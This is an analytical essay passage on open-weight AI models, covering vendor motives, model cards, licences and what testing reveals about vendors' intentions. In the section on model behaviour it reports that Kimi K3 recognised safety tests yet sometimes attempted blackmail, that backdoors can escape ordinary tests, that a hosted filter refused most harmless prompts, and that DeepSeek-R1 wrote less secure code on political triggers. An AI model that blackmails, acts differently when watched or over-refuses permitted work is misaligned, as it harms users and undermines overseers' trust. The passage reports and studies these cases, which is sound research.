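Anthropic was the only leading American developer of closed models that did not sign the letter. Its critics accused it of wanting a ban on open weights to protect its business. On 27 July Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good" and agreed with the letter that they strengthen competition and give customers more control.

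He is mainly worried that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. This danger is the same whether or not that government publishes the weights. His secondary worry is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He thinks that open weights may increase this risk, but that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing to stop criminals.

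Amodei instead asks the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and to act against industrial-scale distillation. He also wants governments to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He rejects the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a vaccine campaign takes years.

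Techdirt argues that Amodei opposes a ban in name but supports conditions that would make good open models very hard to produce. It argues that if tests can catch a dangerous model however its vendor made it, a crackdown on distillation only hinders cheaper competitors without improving safety. It also says compulsory tests could become paperwork that only large companies can afford, and accuses Anthropic of using warnings about its own models as marketing. Techdirt concedes that the chip controls aren't aimed at a rival business model, and that the tests would apply to Claude too.

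Amodei has a good answer to Techdirt's view that tests make measures against distillation redundant. He links distillation mainly to his worry about authoritarian states, and a government that builds a model in secret will not submit it for a test. He also answers part of the complaint about cost, because the proposals he supports would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities.

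Despite his answer, Anthropic still has an interest in the matter. The company had recently complained to a US Senate committee that Alibaba had carried out the largest known distillation operation against it, so a crackdown would directly protect its product. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's concerns about cyberattacks credible but warns that restrictions may favour large AI companies.

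### Motive as an argument

Critics said Nvidia took its position because it wanted to sell chips, and Anthropic because it wanted to sell access to Claude. Such motives aren't enough to show that a position is wrong, because the two companies contradict each other on whether open weights help defenders, and they can't both be wrong about that.

Comparing the three closed-model companies is more informative. *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026) points out that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all depended on selling access to closed models. Google and OpenAI signed, so this shared interest can't fully explain why Anthropic refused. Refusing also strained Anthropic's relations with developers and policymakers while it was preparing to sell shares. This is only modest evidence of conviction, because Anthropic also benefits commercially from its reputation for caution, which signing would have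 damaged.

Amodei's past statements support him somewhat. He wrote that he had held these views for years and had set them out in an essay six months before the dispute, so he didn't invent them to answer the letter. But Anthropic's interest in closed models was just as old. And if harmless open models are a public good, outsiders may reasonably ask why Anthropic hadn't published even a small one. This is a gap in his case, though he had never promised to release one.

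Future conduct could provide better evidence about both sides. Amodei wrote that tests should determine whether open models carry more risk. If a capable open model passed demanding tests and Anthropic still campaigned against its release, the charge of self-interest would become much stronger. The letter's signatories favour "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". That commitment would be tested if an open model were shown to help someone make a pandemic virus, and Nvidia and Microsoft had to decide whether to support withholding it and lose the business it would have brought them.

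## What model cards, licences and use policies show

Few vendors make promises as precise as Moonshot's, but nearly all publish a model card and a licence with the weights, and some add a use policy. Each document usually covers one model, so outsiders can compare them across vendors and releases.

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that developers publish a model card with each model, a short document describing its intended uses and how well it performed for different groups of people. Someone choosing software that detects smiles in photographs, for example, could check whether it made more mistakes with older faces. The card was meant to help people decide whether a model suited a task, and it has no heading for the developer's reasons for releasing the model. Hugging Face later adopted the card for the models on its site. Its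 template has sections on bias, risks and limitations, but developers can leave them out.

### What the most popular models document

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines the 500 open-weight models with the most downloads on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. It records which documents came with each model and searches the model cards for safety terms in twelve categories taken from a risk framework by NIST, the US standards agency.

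| What comes with the model | Models out of 500 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |

The amount of safety vocabulary in a card varied by vendor. Cards from Meta and Google contained many of the terms, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. Cards from the same vendor also tended to have similar wording. Popularity, measured by downloads, explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of terms. The study used a regression only for popularity. It compared vendors by grouping their cards, so it doesn't measure how much of the variation the vendor accounts for.

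Counting keywords is a crude way to measure safety content. The list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers includes every word that begins with "capabilit". A vendor that mentions its model's coding capabilities is therefore counted as discussing these dangers, and the 256 models that Chae and colleagues count in this category may include many such cases. Similarly, the list for information security includes "availability" and "integrity". A raw count also favours long cards, and it does not distinguish "we did not test for bias" from a page of test results.

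Chae and colleagues describe two further faults that a word count would miss. Many cards warn in general terms, for example that the model may produce harmful content, without explaining what the vendor tested or when the safeguards failed. Vendors also rarely disclose in a standard way that they trained a model on another model's outputs, so readers can't tell whether the vendor chose how the model refuses requests or whether that behaviour resulted from distillation.

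*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) graded how thoroughly 100 model cards on Hugging Face covered each topic. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, test scores and computing needs. About 65% covered safety testing and about 60% covered bias, often superficially. The cards used 947 different section titles, including 97 for usage information, so readers may struggle to find the same facts in two cards.

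### Open and closed vendors compared

The Atlas also scored the public documentation of 50 models, open and closed. Three language models classified each topic as absent, merely mentioned or covered in detail, and the majority classification stood. The largest developers, including xAI, Anthropic and Meta, scored about 80%, while most others scored below 60%. Omissions about deceptive behaviour, hallucinations and child safety lowered scores the most.

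*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of a survey that began in 2023, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions and put xAI in joint last place, with 14 points. This result differs so much from the Atlas's partly because the Atlas gives 45% of its marks to safety testing and serious risks, whereas the index also covers training data, computing power, usage and internal oversight. A company can document its safety tests well and disclose almost nothing else, so a single transparency score is a poor guide to what it discloses about its values.

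The index scored each company on its flagship model. The five companies with open flagships averaged 50 points, compared with 35 for the eight with closed ones. Most of that lead comes from IBM, which scored 95, the highest score in the index's history. Without IBM, the open group averages 39. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models were far more influential than IBM's, averaged 30.

These three did particularly badly on the five questions about risk, of which Meta and DeepSeek each satisfied one and Alibaba none. Of the 13 companies, only IBM, AI21 Labs, Anthropic and OpenAI tested their models for risks before release and published the results at launch.

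They did better on the four questions about how the model should behave, where Meta and DeepSeek each satisfied three and Alibaba two. But those questions are not very demanding. A company could satisfy two of them by publishing the default instructions it gives the model and letting users see the model's reasoning, without explaining what the model should refuse or why.

Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, scored 41 releases on 24 questions about training from the same index. Open-weight releases satisfied 5.2 of the 24 on average, while releases that met a stricter standard of openness satisfied 16.1. Part of this gap is automatic, because access to data and code counts towards both the standard and the score.

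Vendors also tended to disclose less over time. In Islam and Zaman's 24 comparisons of successive releases in the same family, the score fell 11 times and rose only six times. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3. For the first Llama, Meta listed its data sources and the share of training text from each, but its later reports contain no equivalent list.

### The Inkling card, line by line

Most of Thinking Machines' model card for Inkling covers architecture, hardware and test scores. Only a few lines bear on the company's values:

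| Question | What the card contains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | The weights are open "to support research, fine-tuning and integration into third-party products" | What the company gains from this |
| Intended behaviour | The model should suit general conversation and follow instructions. The company tested whether it refuses "genuinely harmful" requests without refusing harmless ones, and whether it flatters, manipulates, encourages delusions or makes users emotionally dependent | Where harm begins, and how the model should treat contested subjects |
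| Accepted risk | The model sometimes complies with harmful requests that users phrase indirectly or as role-play. The company found no material increase in danger over existing open models | How often this happens, and what result would have stopped the release |

The line about motive describes what other developers can do with the weights, which is true of almost any open model. The company's longer July statement gives more of its reasons. The card names the company's Tinker service as the first way to access the model, which hints at the commercial interest.

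Readers have to infer most of the intended behaviour from the list of tests. Thinking Machines presumably tested for flattery because it doesn't want the model to flatter people, but the card doesn't include the results.

Inkling's model card includes results from FORTRESS, which mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that resemble them. Inkling scored 78.0% on the dangerous requests and 95.9% on the harmless ones, where a high score means the model rarely refuses them. Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5 scored 96.0% and 55.1% respectively. Inkling therefore answers far more harmless requests than Claude does, but also more dangerous ones. This is the card's most concrete information about how the model trades helpfulness against caution, though it doesn't establish that the company intended this balance.

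The card is most open about the risks Thinking Machines accepted. The company discloses a specific weakness and passes part of the responsibility to the companies that deploy the model, advising them to add their own filters and have people check important outputs. But it plays down the weakness as "consistent with what you would see from any open-weight model". On the dangerous requests in FORTRESS, the open models in the company's own table range from 36% to 78%, so their levels of caution differ widely.

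Two weeks later Thinking Machines released Inkling-Small, which scored 71.6% on the same requests. The safety section of its model card repeats the earlier text almost word for word. Since the company used nearly the same wording for a weaker result, readers can learn little about either model from it.

The card also leaves the gap in model ancestry that Chae and colleagues describe. It lists public, third-party and synthetic sources of training data but doesn't name the models that generated the synthetic data. According to the Axios report, one of them was Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which the card mentions only as a comparison in its table of test scores.

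### The Kimi K3 card

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card for the company's open flagship of July 2026, includes even less on these questions. Moonshot's stated purpose is to make "frontier intelligence openly available for research, deployment, and further innovation". A vendor with almost any motive could have written that, so it provides almost no evidence about Moonshot's own motive.

Moonshot's model card for K3 presents long coding sessions "with minimal human oversight" as a feature, which is some evidence of what Moonshot wanted the model to do. The card doesn't describe what the model should refuse, and it has no section on safety, risks or training data. Moonshot reports results on 45 tests, none of them dedicated to how K3 handles harmful requests.

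Refusals come up only in a footnote about rival models. Moonshot's in-house coding test includes some security tasks, and the company notes that Claude Fable 5 refused one of the 80 tasks and used a fallback on 13, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused ten. It gives no refusal count for K3. Moonshot may regard refusals mainly as a cause of lost points, or it may only have wanted to explain why its rivals' scores might be low.

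This card also shows how badly the keyword method can misclassify text. Under Chae and colleagues' list, "native vision capabilities" would count as a mention of both weapons of mass destruction and information security, and "interactive visualizations" would count towards the category on how people relate to AI.

### What silence means

K3's card leaves out safety, but it links to a blog post and a full technical report that may discuss it. Researchers who study disclosure are generally careful about what they infer from such omissions. *Silent Updates* (2026), an evaluation of what AI providers disclose to the public, warns that a low score is not evidence of misconduct or an intention to deceive. Islam and Zaman treat a score of zero as insufficient disclosure and don't conclude that the vendor skipped the practice.

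Economists have an argument for judging silence much more harshly. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, customers should treat silence as bad news, which forces nearly everyone to disclose. Suppose five vendors run the same safety test and their models score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 out of 100. Customers know the scores but not which vendor got which.

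1. If nobody publishes, customers assume that every model scores the average, 50. The vendors with 90 and 70 gain by publishing.
2. The three silent vendors now average 30, so the vendor with 50 gains by publishing.
3. The remaining two average 20, so the vendor with 30 publishes as well.
4. Customers can now work out that the last silent vendor scored 10.

Economists call this **unravelling**, because silence protects fewer and fewer vendors until it protects nobody. It depends on several conditions:

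- Customers know that the vendor has a result to publish.
- The vendor can't get away with publishing a false result.
- Publishing costs the vendor little.
- Customers notice when a result is missing, and care about it.

Open-weight releases often fail the first condition. Suppose five more vendors have never run the test, and customers can't tell them apart from vendors that are hiding a result. Customers expect an untested model to score 50 on average. The vendors whose models scored 90, 70 and 50 still publish, but the vendor with 30 now keeps quiet, because customers assume that a silent vendor's model scores about 41. The vendor with 10 gains more by staying silent. A vendor that expects a bad result also has a reason not to run the test.

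Wan and colleagues point out that a company that reports its model's risks may face more lawsuits from people the model harms, and that copyright cases discourage companies from describing their training data. So a vendor that stops naming its data sources, as Meta did after the first Llama, may be trying to avoid lawsuits. Such a change is still more informative than an omission from a vendor's first model card, because the vendor has already shown that it could collect and publish the information.

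The finding about downloads suggests that the last condition also fails. If customers punished silence, vendors with thorough cards should attract more downloads, at least among models of similar quality. Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between documentation and downloads. This evidence is suggestive at best, because counting keywords is a poor measure of documentation and can hide a real relationship. The study also didn't control for model size and ability, which affect what people download.

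Buyers may apply more pressure when they bear the risk themselves. In the transparency index, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points, more than twice the average of companies that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that businesses ask for assurances because they take on some of a model's risks when they build products on it. However, one company declined to take part, saying this kind of transparency was inappropriate for vendors that sell to businesses.

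Refusing to take part is weak evidence in any case. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, the centre that produces the index, 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. Nvidia declined, though it publishes much more of its training data than most vendors. Another company said its staff were too busy.

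K3's card should therefore make outsiders slightly less confident that Moonshot tested the model thoroughly, but they shouldn't assume the worst. The omission doesn't seem to have put customers off. Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that, on the day the weights came out, seven providers were already offering the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models.

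### What licences permit

A vendor can leave a heading in a model card blank, but its licence has to settle what other people may do with the model. Five licences illustrate the range:

| Licence | Main commercial condition | Rules about how people use the model |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | None | None |
| Apache 2.0 | None | None |
| Llama 4 | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission | Meta's acceptable use policy |
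| Kimi K2 | Very large products must display the model's name | None |
| Kimi K3 | As for K2, and large hosting businesses need an agreement with Moonshot | Obey the law |

Apache 2.0 is the most common licence in the study by Chae and colleagues. It covers 223 of the 500 models, and MIT covers another 63. Both are permissive licences whose main condition is that people keep the required notices. Apache 2.0 also grants rights to the vendor's patents, which users lose if they sue over patents in the same work. MIT doesn't mention patents. SPDX's *Apache License 2.0*, a reference copy of the text, describes the copyright licence as "perpetual" and "irrevocable", so a vendor that dislikes what someone is doing can't later withdraw that licence.

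Thinking Machines, Alibaba and many academic groups all use the Apache 2.0 licence, so a developer's choice of it is as weak a clue to motive as the decision to release the weights.

The *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* requires companies to get a separate licence from Meta if their products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the model's release. A startup that reaches that size later is unaffected. In practice, the clause applies to a small number of very large companies, many of them Meta's rivals.

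Fortune (2023) noticed the same threshold in the Llama 2 licence and thought it clashed with the altruistic tone of Meta's announcement. The licence also prohibited people from using the model to improve other language models. Meta kept this rule for Llama 3, forbidding the use of the model or its output "to improve any other large language model" except Llama itself. The Llama 3.2 licence does not contain the clause. The ban protected Meta against competitors who might have distilled its model and had no obvious ethical purpose.

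### Moonshot's change from K2 to K3

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence with one added condition. If a commercial product had more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, its owner had to "prominently display 'Kimi K2' on the user interface". The clause required no payment but would have brought Moonshot publicity from the most successful products.

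A year later Moonshot AI wrote a new licence for K3. It keeps the rule about displaying the name and adds one for any business that sells access to language models or fine-tuning. If such a business and its affiliates together earn more than $20 million over twelve months, it "must enter into a separate agreement with Moonshot AI" before using K3 commercially. The limit applies to all revenue, so a large cloud provider needs an agreement even if it earns little from K3. Companies that use the model only internally are exempt, as are customers of hosts that Moonshot has certified.

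The K3 licence lets Moonshot refuse large hosts or ask them for a share of their income. This limits the competition that would normally push down the price of an open model. Most of the seven early providers charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The licence may have discouraged them from charging less, although K3 is also expensive to run.

The new licence is good evidence that Moonshot wants to make money by selling access to K3. It doesn't prove that Moonshot's enthusiasm for openness is insincere, because research groups, ordinary businesses and small hosts can still use the model freely. Willison gives the company credit for calling K3 "open weight" and never "open source".

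Alibaba similarly uses different licences within one model family. According to RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an industry analyst's overview from September 2026, Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under Apache 2.0 but put commercial restrictions on the 2.4-trillion-parameter version. The commercial restrictions suggest that misuse was not Alibaba's main worry, because one would expect a licence meant to prevent misuse to restrict harmful uses.

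### When the licence undercuts the use policy

Alibaba published a usage policy for Qwen in 2025 that covers high-risk uses and the protection of minors, among other things. But Chae and colleagues found that neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Qwen accounted for 96 of the 500 models in their sample, most of them under Apache 2.0.

Suppose a company downloads a Qwen model and uses it for something Alibaba's policy forbids but the law allows. Apache 2.0 gives the company broad rights to use the model, on conditions such as keeping notices. If the company has met those conditions, it has Alibaba's permission. To stop it, Alibaba would have to show that the company had also agreed to the policy. Chae and colleagues explain that American courts are generally reluctant to enforce terms merely posted on a website, unless the user knew or should have known about them. A company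 that got the model from Hugging Face may never have seen Alibaba's site.

The policy's penalties include warnings and removal, which suit Alibaba's own online service but not a downloaded copy. Alibaba may have written the policy mainly for that service. If so, the company is not being hypocritical, but the policy is little evidence of what it will tolerate from people who download the weights.

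Meta avoids this conflict by making its use policy part of the Llama licence, so breaking the policy also breaks the licence. Meta still has to find out about a violation before it can act. Whether copyright protects model weights is also unsettled. If it doesn't, a vendor may have to rely on contract law, which is harder to use against someone who received a copy from a third party.

The absence of ethical restrictions is weak evidence of indifference, however. The Open Source Initiative doesn't approve software licences that forbid particular fields of use, so a vendor that wants a familiar open-source licence has to leave out its ethical rules, even if it believes in them strongly. DeepSeek's own licence, which covered some of its earlier models, banned military use. The company has since moved to the MIT licence, which has no such ban. It may have become more relaxed about military use,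 but it may equally have wanted a licence that developers already knew and trusted.

Some groups use custom terms despite the drawbacks. BigScience, the research collaboration behind the language model BLOOM, wrote a "responsible AI licence" that restricts how people may use the model. The licence is better evidence of ethical concern than a policy on a separate web page, because the group gave up the open-source label to use it.

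Most use policies are less distinctive. The five major policies that Chae and colleagues compared all forbid illegal use, deception and harm to others. Vendors with very different values could agree to these rules, and they rarely have to spend money enforcing them against people who run the weights privately.

Commercial clauses are more informative because they differ between vendors and affect companies that the vendor can identify and sue. Moonshot had to decide which businesses should pay, and risked losing some of them as hosts for K3. Its licence is quite good evidence of how it hopes to make money, but the only rule of conduct in it, that users "must comply with applicable laws and regulations", adds nothing to what the law already requires.

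## What the model's own behaviour shows

A vendor that publishes little about its intentions still publishes the model. Some people conclude that the documents hardly matter, because "the weights speak for themselves". Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. The weights are public.
2. Anyone can test them.
3. Tests reveal how the model behaves.
4. Its behaviour reveals what the vendor intended.

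Open weights make some tests more trustworthy. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded Zhipu's model and ran it on its own servers, where Zhipu couldn't watch or interfere. But tests can miss much of a model's behaviour, and the behaviour they find often has several possible causes.

### What a test can miss

A company that hosts a model can add filters or hidden instructions, so tests may measure these as well as the model itself. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) compared two ways of running Moonshot's model. Through Moonshot's own service, K3 refused 98% of unsafe prompts but also 70% of harmless ones, largely because a filter returned empty answers. When another company hosted the published weights without that filter, K3 refused 86.5% of unsafe prompts and 4% of harmless ones.

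Other behaviour appears only under rare conditions. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) measured how well models answer questions about company reports and incidentally found censorship. Eight Chinese models refused 18 times in 23,736 attempts, while no other model refused. All three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. A random sample of 300 of the 23,736 attempts would have had about an 80% chance of containing no refusals.

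If a model passes 1,000 random tests without a failure, the result shows with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time. A model used a million times a day could still fail about 3,000 times a day. That limit also assumes the tests resemble real use. If someone has trained a backdoor into the model, so that it misbehaves when it reads a particular phrase, ordinary tests will almost never contain that phrase. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass through many hands, which gives more people a chance to introduce a backdoor.

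Models can also detect when they are being tested. Agarwal gave K3 scenarios in which it could blackmail someone, leak information or cause a death, then read 100 of its responses by hand. K3 wrote in all 100 that it was in a test. In 53 it named Anthropic, whose researchers had devised the scenarios, so it had presumably learned about them from its training text. A model that behaves well when it detects a test may not behave the same way in real use.

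K3 sometimes attempted blackmail even after identifying the scenario as a test. When the weights were hosted outside Moonshot, it called the scenario a test 91% of the time and attempted blackmail in roughly a quarter of the runs. Through Moonshot's service, it attempted blackmail in 4%. Agarwal changed the host, the filter and the use of written reasoning together, so the audit can't establish which of them caused the difference.

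### Five explanations for one behaviour

Even a complete description of what a model does would not settle why it does it. At least five explanations can fit the same test result:

| Explanation | What it means | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate choice | The vendor wanted the behaviour and trained for it | Training examples or staff guidelines that ask for it |
| Legal duty at home | The vendor trained for it because its government requires it | Vendors under the same law all show it, on the subjects the law covers |
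| Inheritance | The model picked it up from web text or another model's outputs | The base model already shows it, or the model shares odd mistakes with another |
| Lack of effort | The vendor never looked for the problem, or didn't pay to fix it | The vendor has no test results, and a cheap correction works |
| Accident of training | Training for one purpose produced something else | The behaviour changes when the vendor repeats the training with small variations |

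A base model has learned from a large body of text, but its developer hasn't yet trained it to act as an assistant.

The explanations can combine. A law might lead a vendor to train its model to avoid a subject, and the training might accidentally make the model avoid harmless questions that mention it too. Obeying a law is a choice of a kind, but it reveals much less about the vendor's values, because a reluctant company and an enthusiastic one would both comply.

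A model can inherit habits from ordinary web pages. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek has disclosed that some of the web pages it trained on contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but it denies adding such answers on purpose in the final phase of that training. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested Zhipu may have distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Zhipu did not respond to a request for comment. If the researchers are right, some of GLM-5.2's habits came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

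### State narratives in Chinese models

In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* describes the test as 190 open questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2 to 3% for the American models.

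That December, CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The 26% isn't comparable with V3.1's 12% because CAISI had added questions since the first study. On the expanded set, DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored about as high in Chinese as Kimi did.

The difference between languages suggests that the models inherited some of this behaviour from their training text, since Chinese text presumably contains more official positions than English text. But inheritance is probably not the whole cause, because the American models would then have done much worse in Chinese too, and their range was only 2 to 3%.

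*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) offers a sharper comparison. It measured how often four Chinese models explicitly refused English requests when the state concerned was China and when it was a foreign one:

| Model | China | Foreign state | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | 79 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% | 74 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% | 58 |
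| Doubao (ByteDance) | 98.6% | 61.1% | 38 |

Four competing companies under one government all show a large gap between the two kinds of request, which is roughly what a legal duty would produce. A model that was only timid about politics would refuse both kinds. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) notes that China's rules require generative AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and prohibit content that could incite subversion or undermine national unity. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) also attributes DeepSeek's censorship to Chinese law, though the committee is not a neutral source, since it was arguing that DeepSeek threatens American security.

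The law doesn't explain why Doubao refused 61% of requests about foreign states when the others refused 11 to 13%. ByteDance may be more cautious, or its training may have extended the refusals to more requests than the company intended. Similar training data could also explain part of the gap that all four models share. A researcher could check this by testing a model that a company outside China had trained on similar Chinese text. If that model answered freely, the text alone would not be the cause.

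Kimi scores low in English on CAISI's test, which measures whether a model repeats talking points, but high on a separate test of refusals. The tests covered different versions of Kimi, and a model that declines to answer may also repeat no talking points at all. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) finds that Chinese models that answer questions about images have moved from refusing sensitive questions to answering them in terms that suit the state. A tester who counted only refusals would record this as an improvement. Vendors may have made the change deliberately, or newer models may just refuse less in general and reproduce the slant in their training text.

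It is also unclear how much of DeepSeek's censorship lies in the weights. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far R1's answers departed from those of other models. R1 stood out in all ten categories on 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China, but not on 100 questions about American politics. However, a copy of R1 on Amazon's cloud did not stand out on the Chinese subjects. Filters, hidden instructions or different settings on one of the services could explain the difference. The result also depends on the comparison group, which was mostly Western, and Western models might have stood out instead if compared with a panel of Chinese models.

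These findings may also become outdated quickly. CAISI's (2026) published evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro includes results on capability and cost but none on state narratives.

### Whether models share their makers' politics

Models from vendors outside China also lean politically. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues looked for such leanings without asking political questions. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked how favourably the writer seemed to view the person. They averaged the ratings for each of 61 tags, such as support for the European Union or for free markets.

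American models' answers in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models' answers in Chinese. The Chinese models' answers were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders, with some exceptions.

The answers varied with the language of the question as well as with the vendor. The main axis of disagreement, which ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, accounted for 54.7% of the variation. Answers in English, French and Spanish were closer to the progressive end, while those in Arabic, Chinese and Russian were closer to the conservative end. Vendors are unlikely to have planned a different outlook for each language, so the models seem more likely to have picked up these differences from the training text in each language. A vendor that never measured the difference would have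 had no reason to correct it.

Vendors' decisions also had some influence. Teuken, the German-led model for European languages, was a clear outlier in French and Spanish. Its developers had written that they aimed to reflect European values, which suggests the difference was deliberate. Baidu's model was more favourable towards central planning, and Alibaba's towards sustainability and disadvantaged groups. Both companies answer to the same government, so a legal duty can't explain the difference. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu built its model for the Chinese market while Alibaba wanted to compete abroad.

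Among the American models, Anthropic's and OpenAI's resembled xAI's Grok, and Meta's resembled Google's Gemini. Few people would have predicted these groups from the public statements of the companies' leaders, which suggests that accidents of data and training matter a lot.

The study's title claims more than its design supports. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify causes, because most vendors disclose too little about how they build their models. Each model also rated its own descriptions, so its leanings could have affected both the descriptions and the ratings. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so they are poor evidence of what the same companies release now.

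### The insecure code of DeepSeek-R1

In November 2025 CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported that R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China. Many readers took this as evidence of sabotage.

CrowdStrike ran the full R1 model directly, to exclude any filters on DeepSeek's app or API. It prepared 50 programming tasks and added irrelevant details about the customer, for example that the code was for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. It combined each task with 121 versions of these details and ran each combination five times, so every model in the study answered 30,250 prompts. Another language model then scored the security of the code. A human analyst also scored 85 of the answers, and compared with those scores, the scoring model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

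Without any such details, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. R1 gave 250 answers for each version of the details, so 68 answers were vulnerable in the Tibet case, compared with about 48 expected at the baseline rate.

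Some of those 20 extra answers may have nothing to do with Tibet. CrowdStrike's post doesn't give the rate for other industrial control systems, as Lawfare notes. An earlier Washington Post report, which Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* reproduces, puts it at 22.8% when the request named no group or place. If both figures come from the same experiment, mentioning Tibet added only 11 vulnerable answers, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance. The case for a political effect therefore depends less on this example than on CrowdStrike's wider finding that code was significantly less secure when requests mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

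R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. R1 would plan a full answer in its reasoning, sometimes including pieces of code, and then reply only that it couldn't assist. CrowdStrike was running the bare model, so the refusal must come from the weights. A fixed refusal that contradicts the model's own plan, on a subject banned in the vendor's home country, looks like the result of training to meet a legal duty. Ordinary web text is a poor explanation, since Western models learned from similar text and rarely refuse.

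The insecure code is harder to explain. Chinese law restricts what AI services may tell people, but nothing in CrowdStrike's account of the law would require insecure code.

Experts gave the Post several possible explanations, including deliberate sabotage. Sabotage would explain the results for Falun Gong and Tibet, but the Post reported the highest rate of flawed code, 42.1%, for Islamic State, which Western models also refuse to help. A government that wanted to harm its domestic opponents would have little reason to target Islamic State most. Such sabotage would also be unreliable, because nearly three quarters of the answers for Tibet were not vulnerable.

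Uneven training data is another possible explanation. Programs from Tibet or Xinjiang may come from less experienced developers, and R1 may have learned to imitate them. Researchers could test this by naming other poor regions in their prompts, ones that have no political dispute with Beijing. If the code for those regions were just as bad, politics would no longer be part of the explanation.

CrowdStrike leans towards an accidental cause, emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow subject leads to bad behaviour on others. By training R1 to follow the party's line, DeepSeek may have unintentionally taught it to associate "Falun Gong" or "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that association may have affected its code. This would also fit the Islamic State result, because any model learns from ordinary text that Islamic State is bad. A Slashdot commenter proposed a simpler accidental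 cause, that any irrelevant detail distracts a model from its task. CrowdStrike's other prompts, which named American companies and other neutral customers, partly control for that.

Few companies would think to check whether code for Tibet is worse than code for Texas, so lack of effort could explain why DeepSeek didn't catch the flaws, but it doesn't explain where they came from.

The same bias appeared, often more strongly, in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. The obvious explanation here is that the smaller model learned the bias from those answers. Giving the original Llama the same prompts could confirm this.

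CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its models specifically to write insecure code. Others were less careful. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* said the figures showed how far DeepSeek "is designed to suppress politically sensitive inputs", which assumes an intention the experiment couldn't establish. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, wrote that the model's performance "declined dramatically", which is strong wording for a rise from 19% to 27%. CrowdStrike's caution about DeepSeek's intent is easier to believe because the company sells security products and benefits when companies worry about AI-written code.

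### Weak safeguards and interested testers

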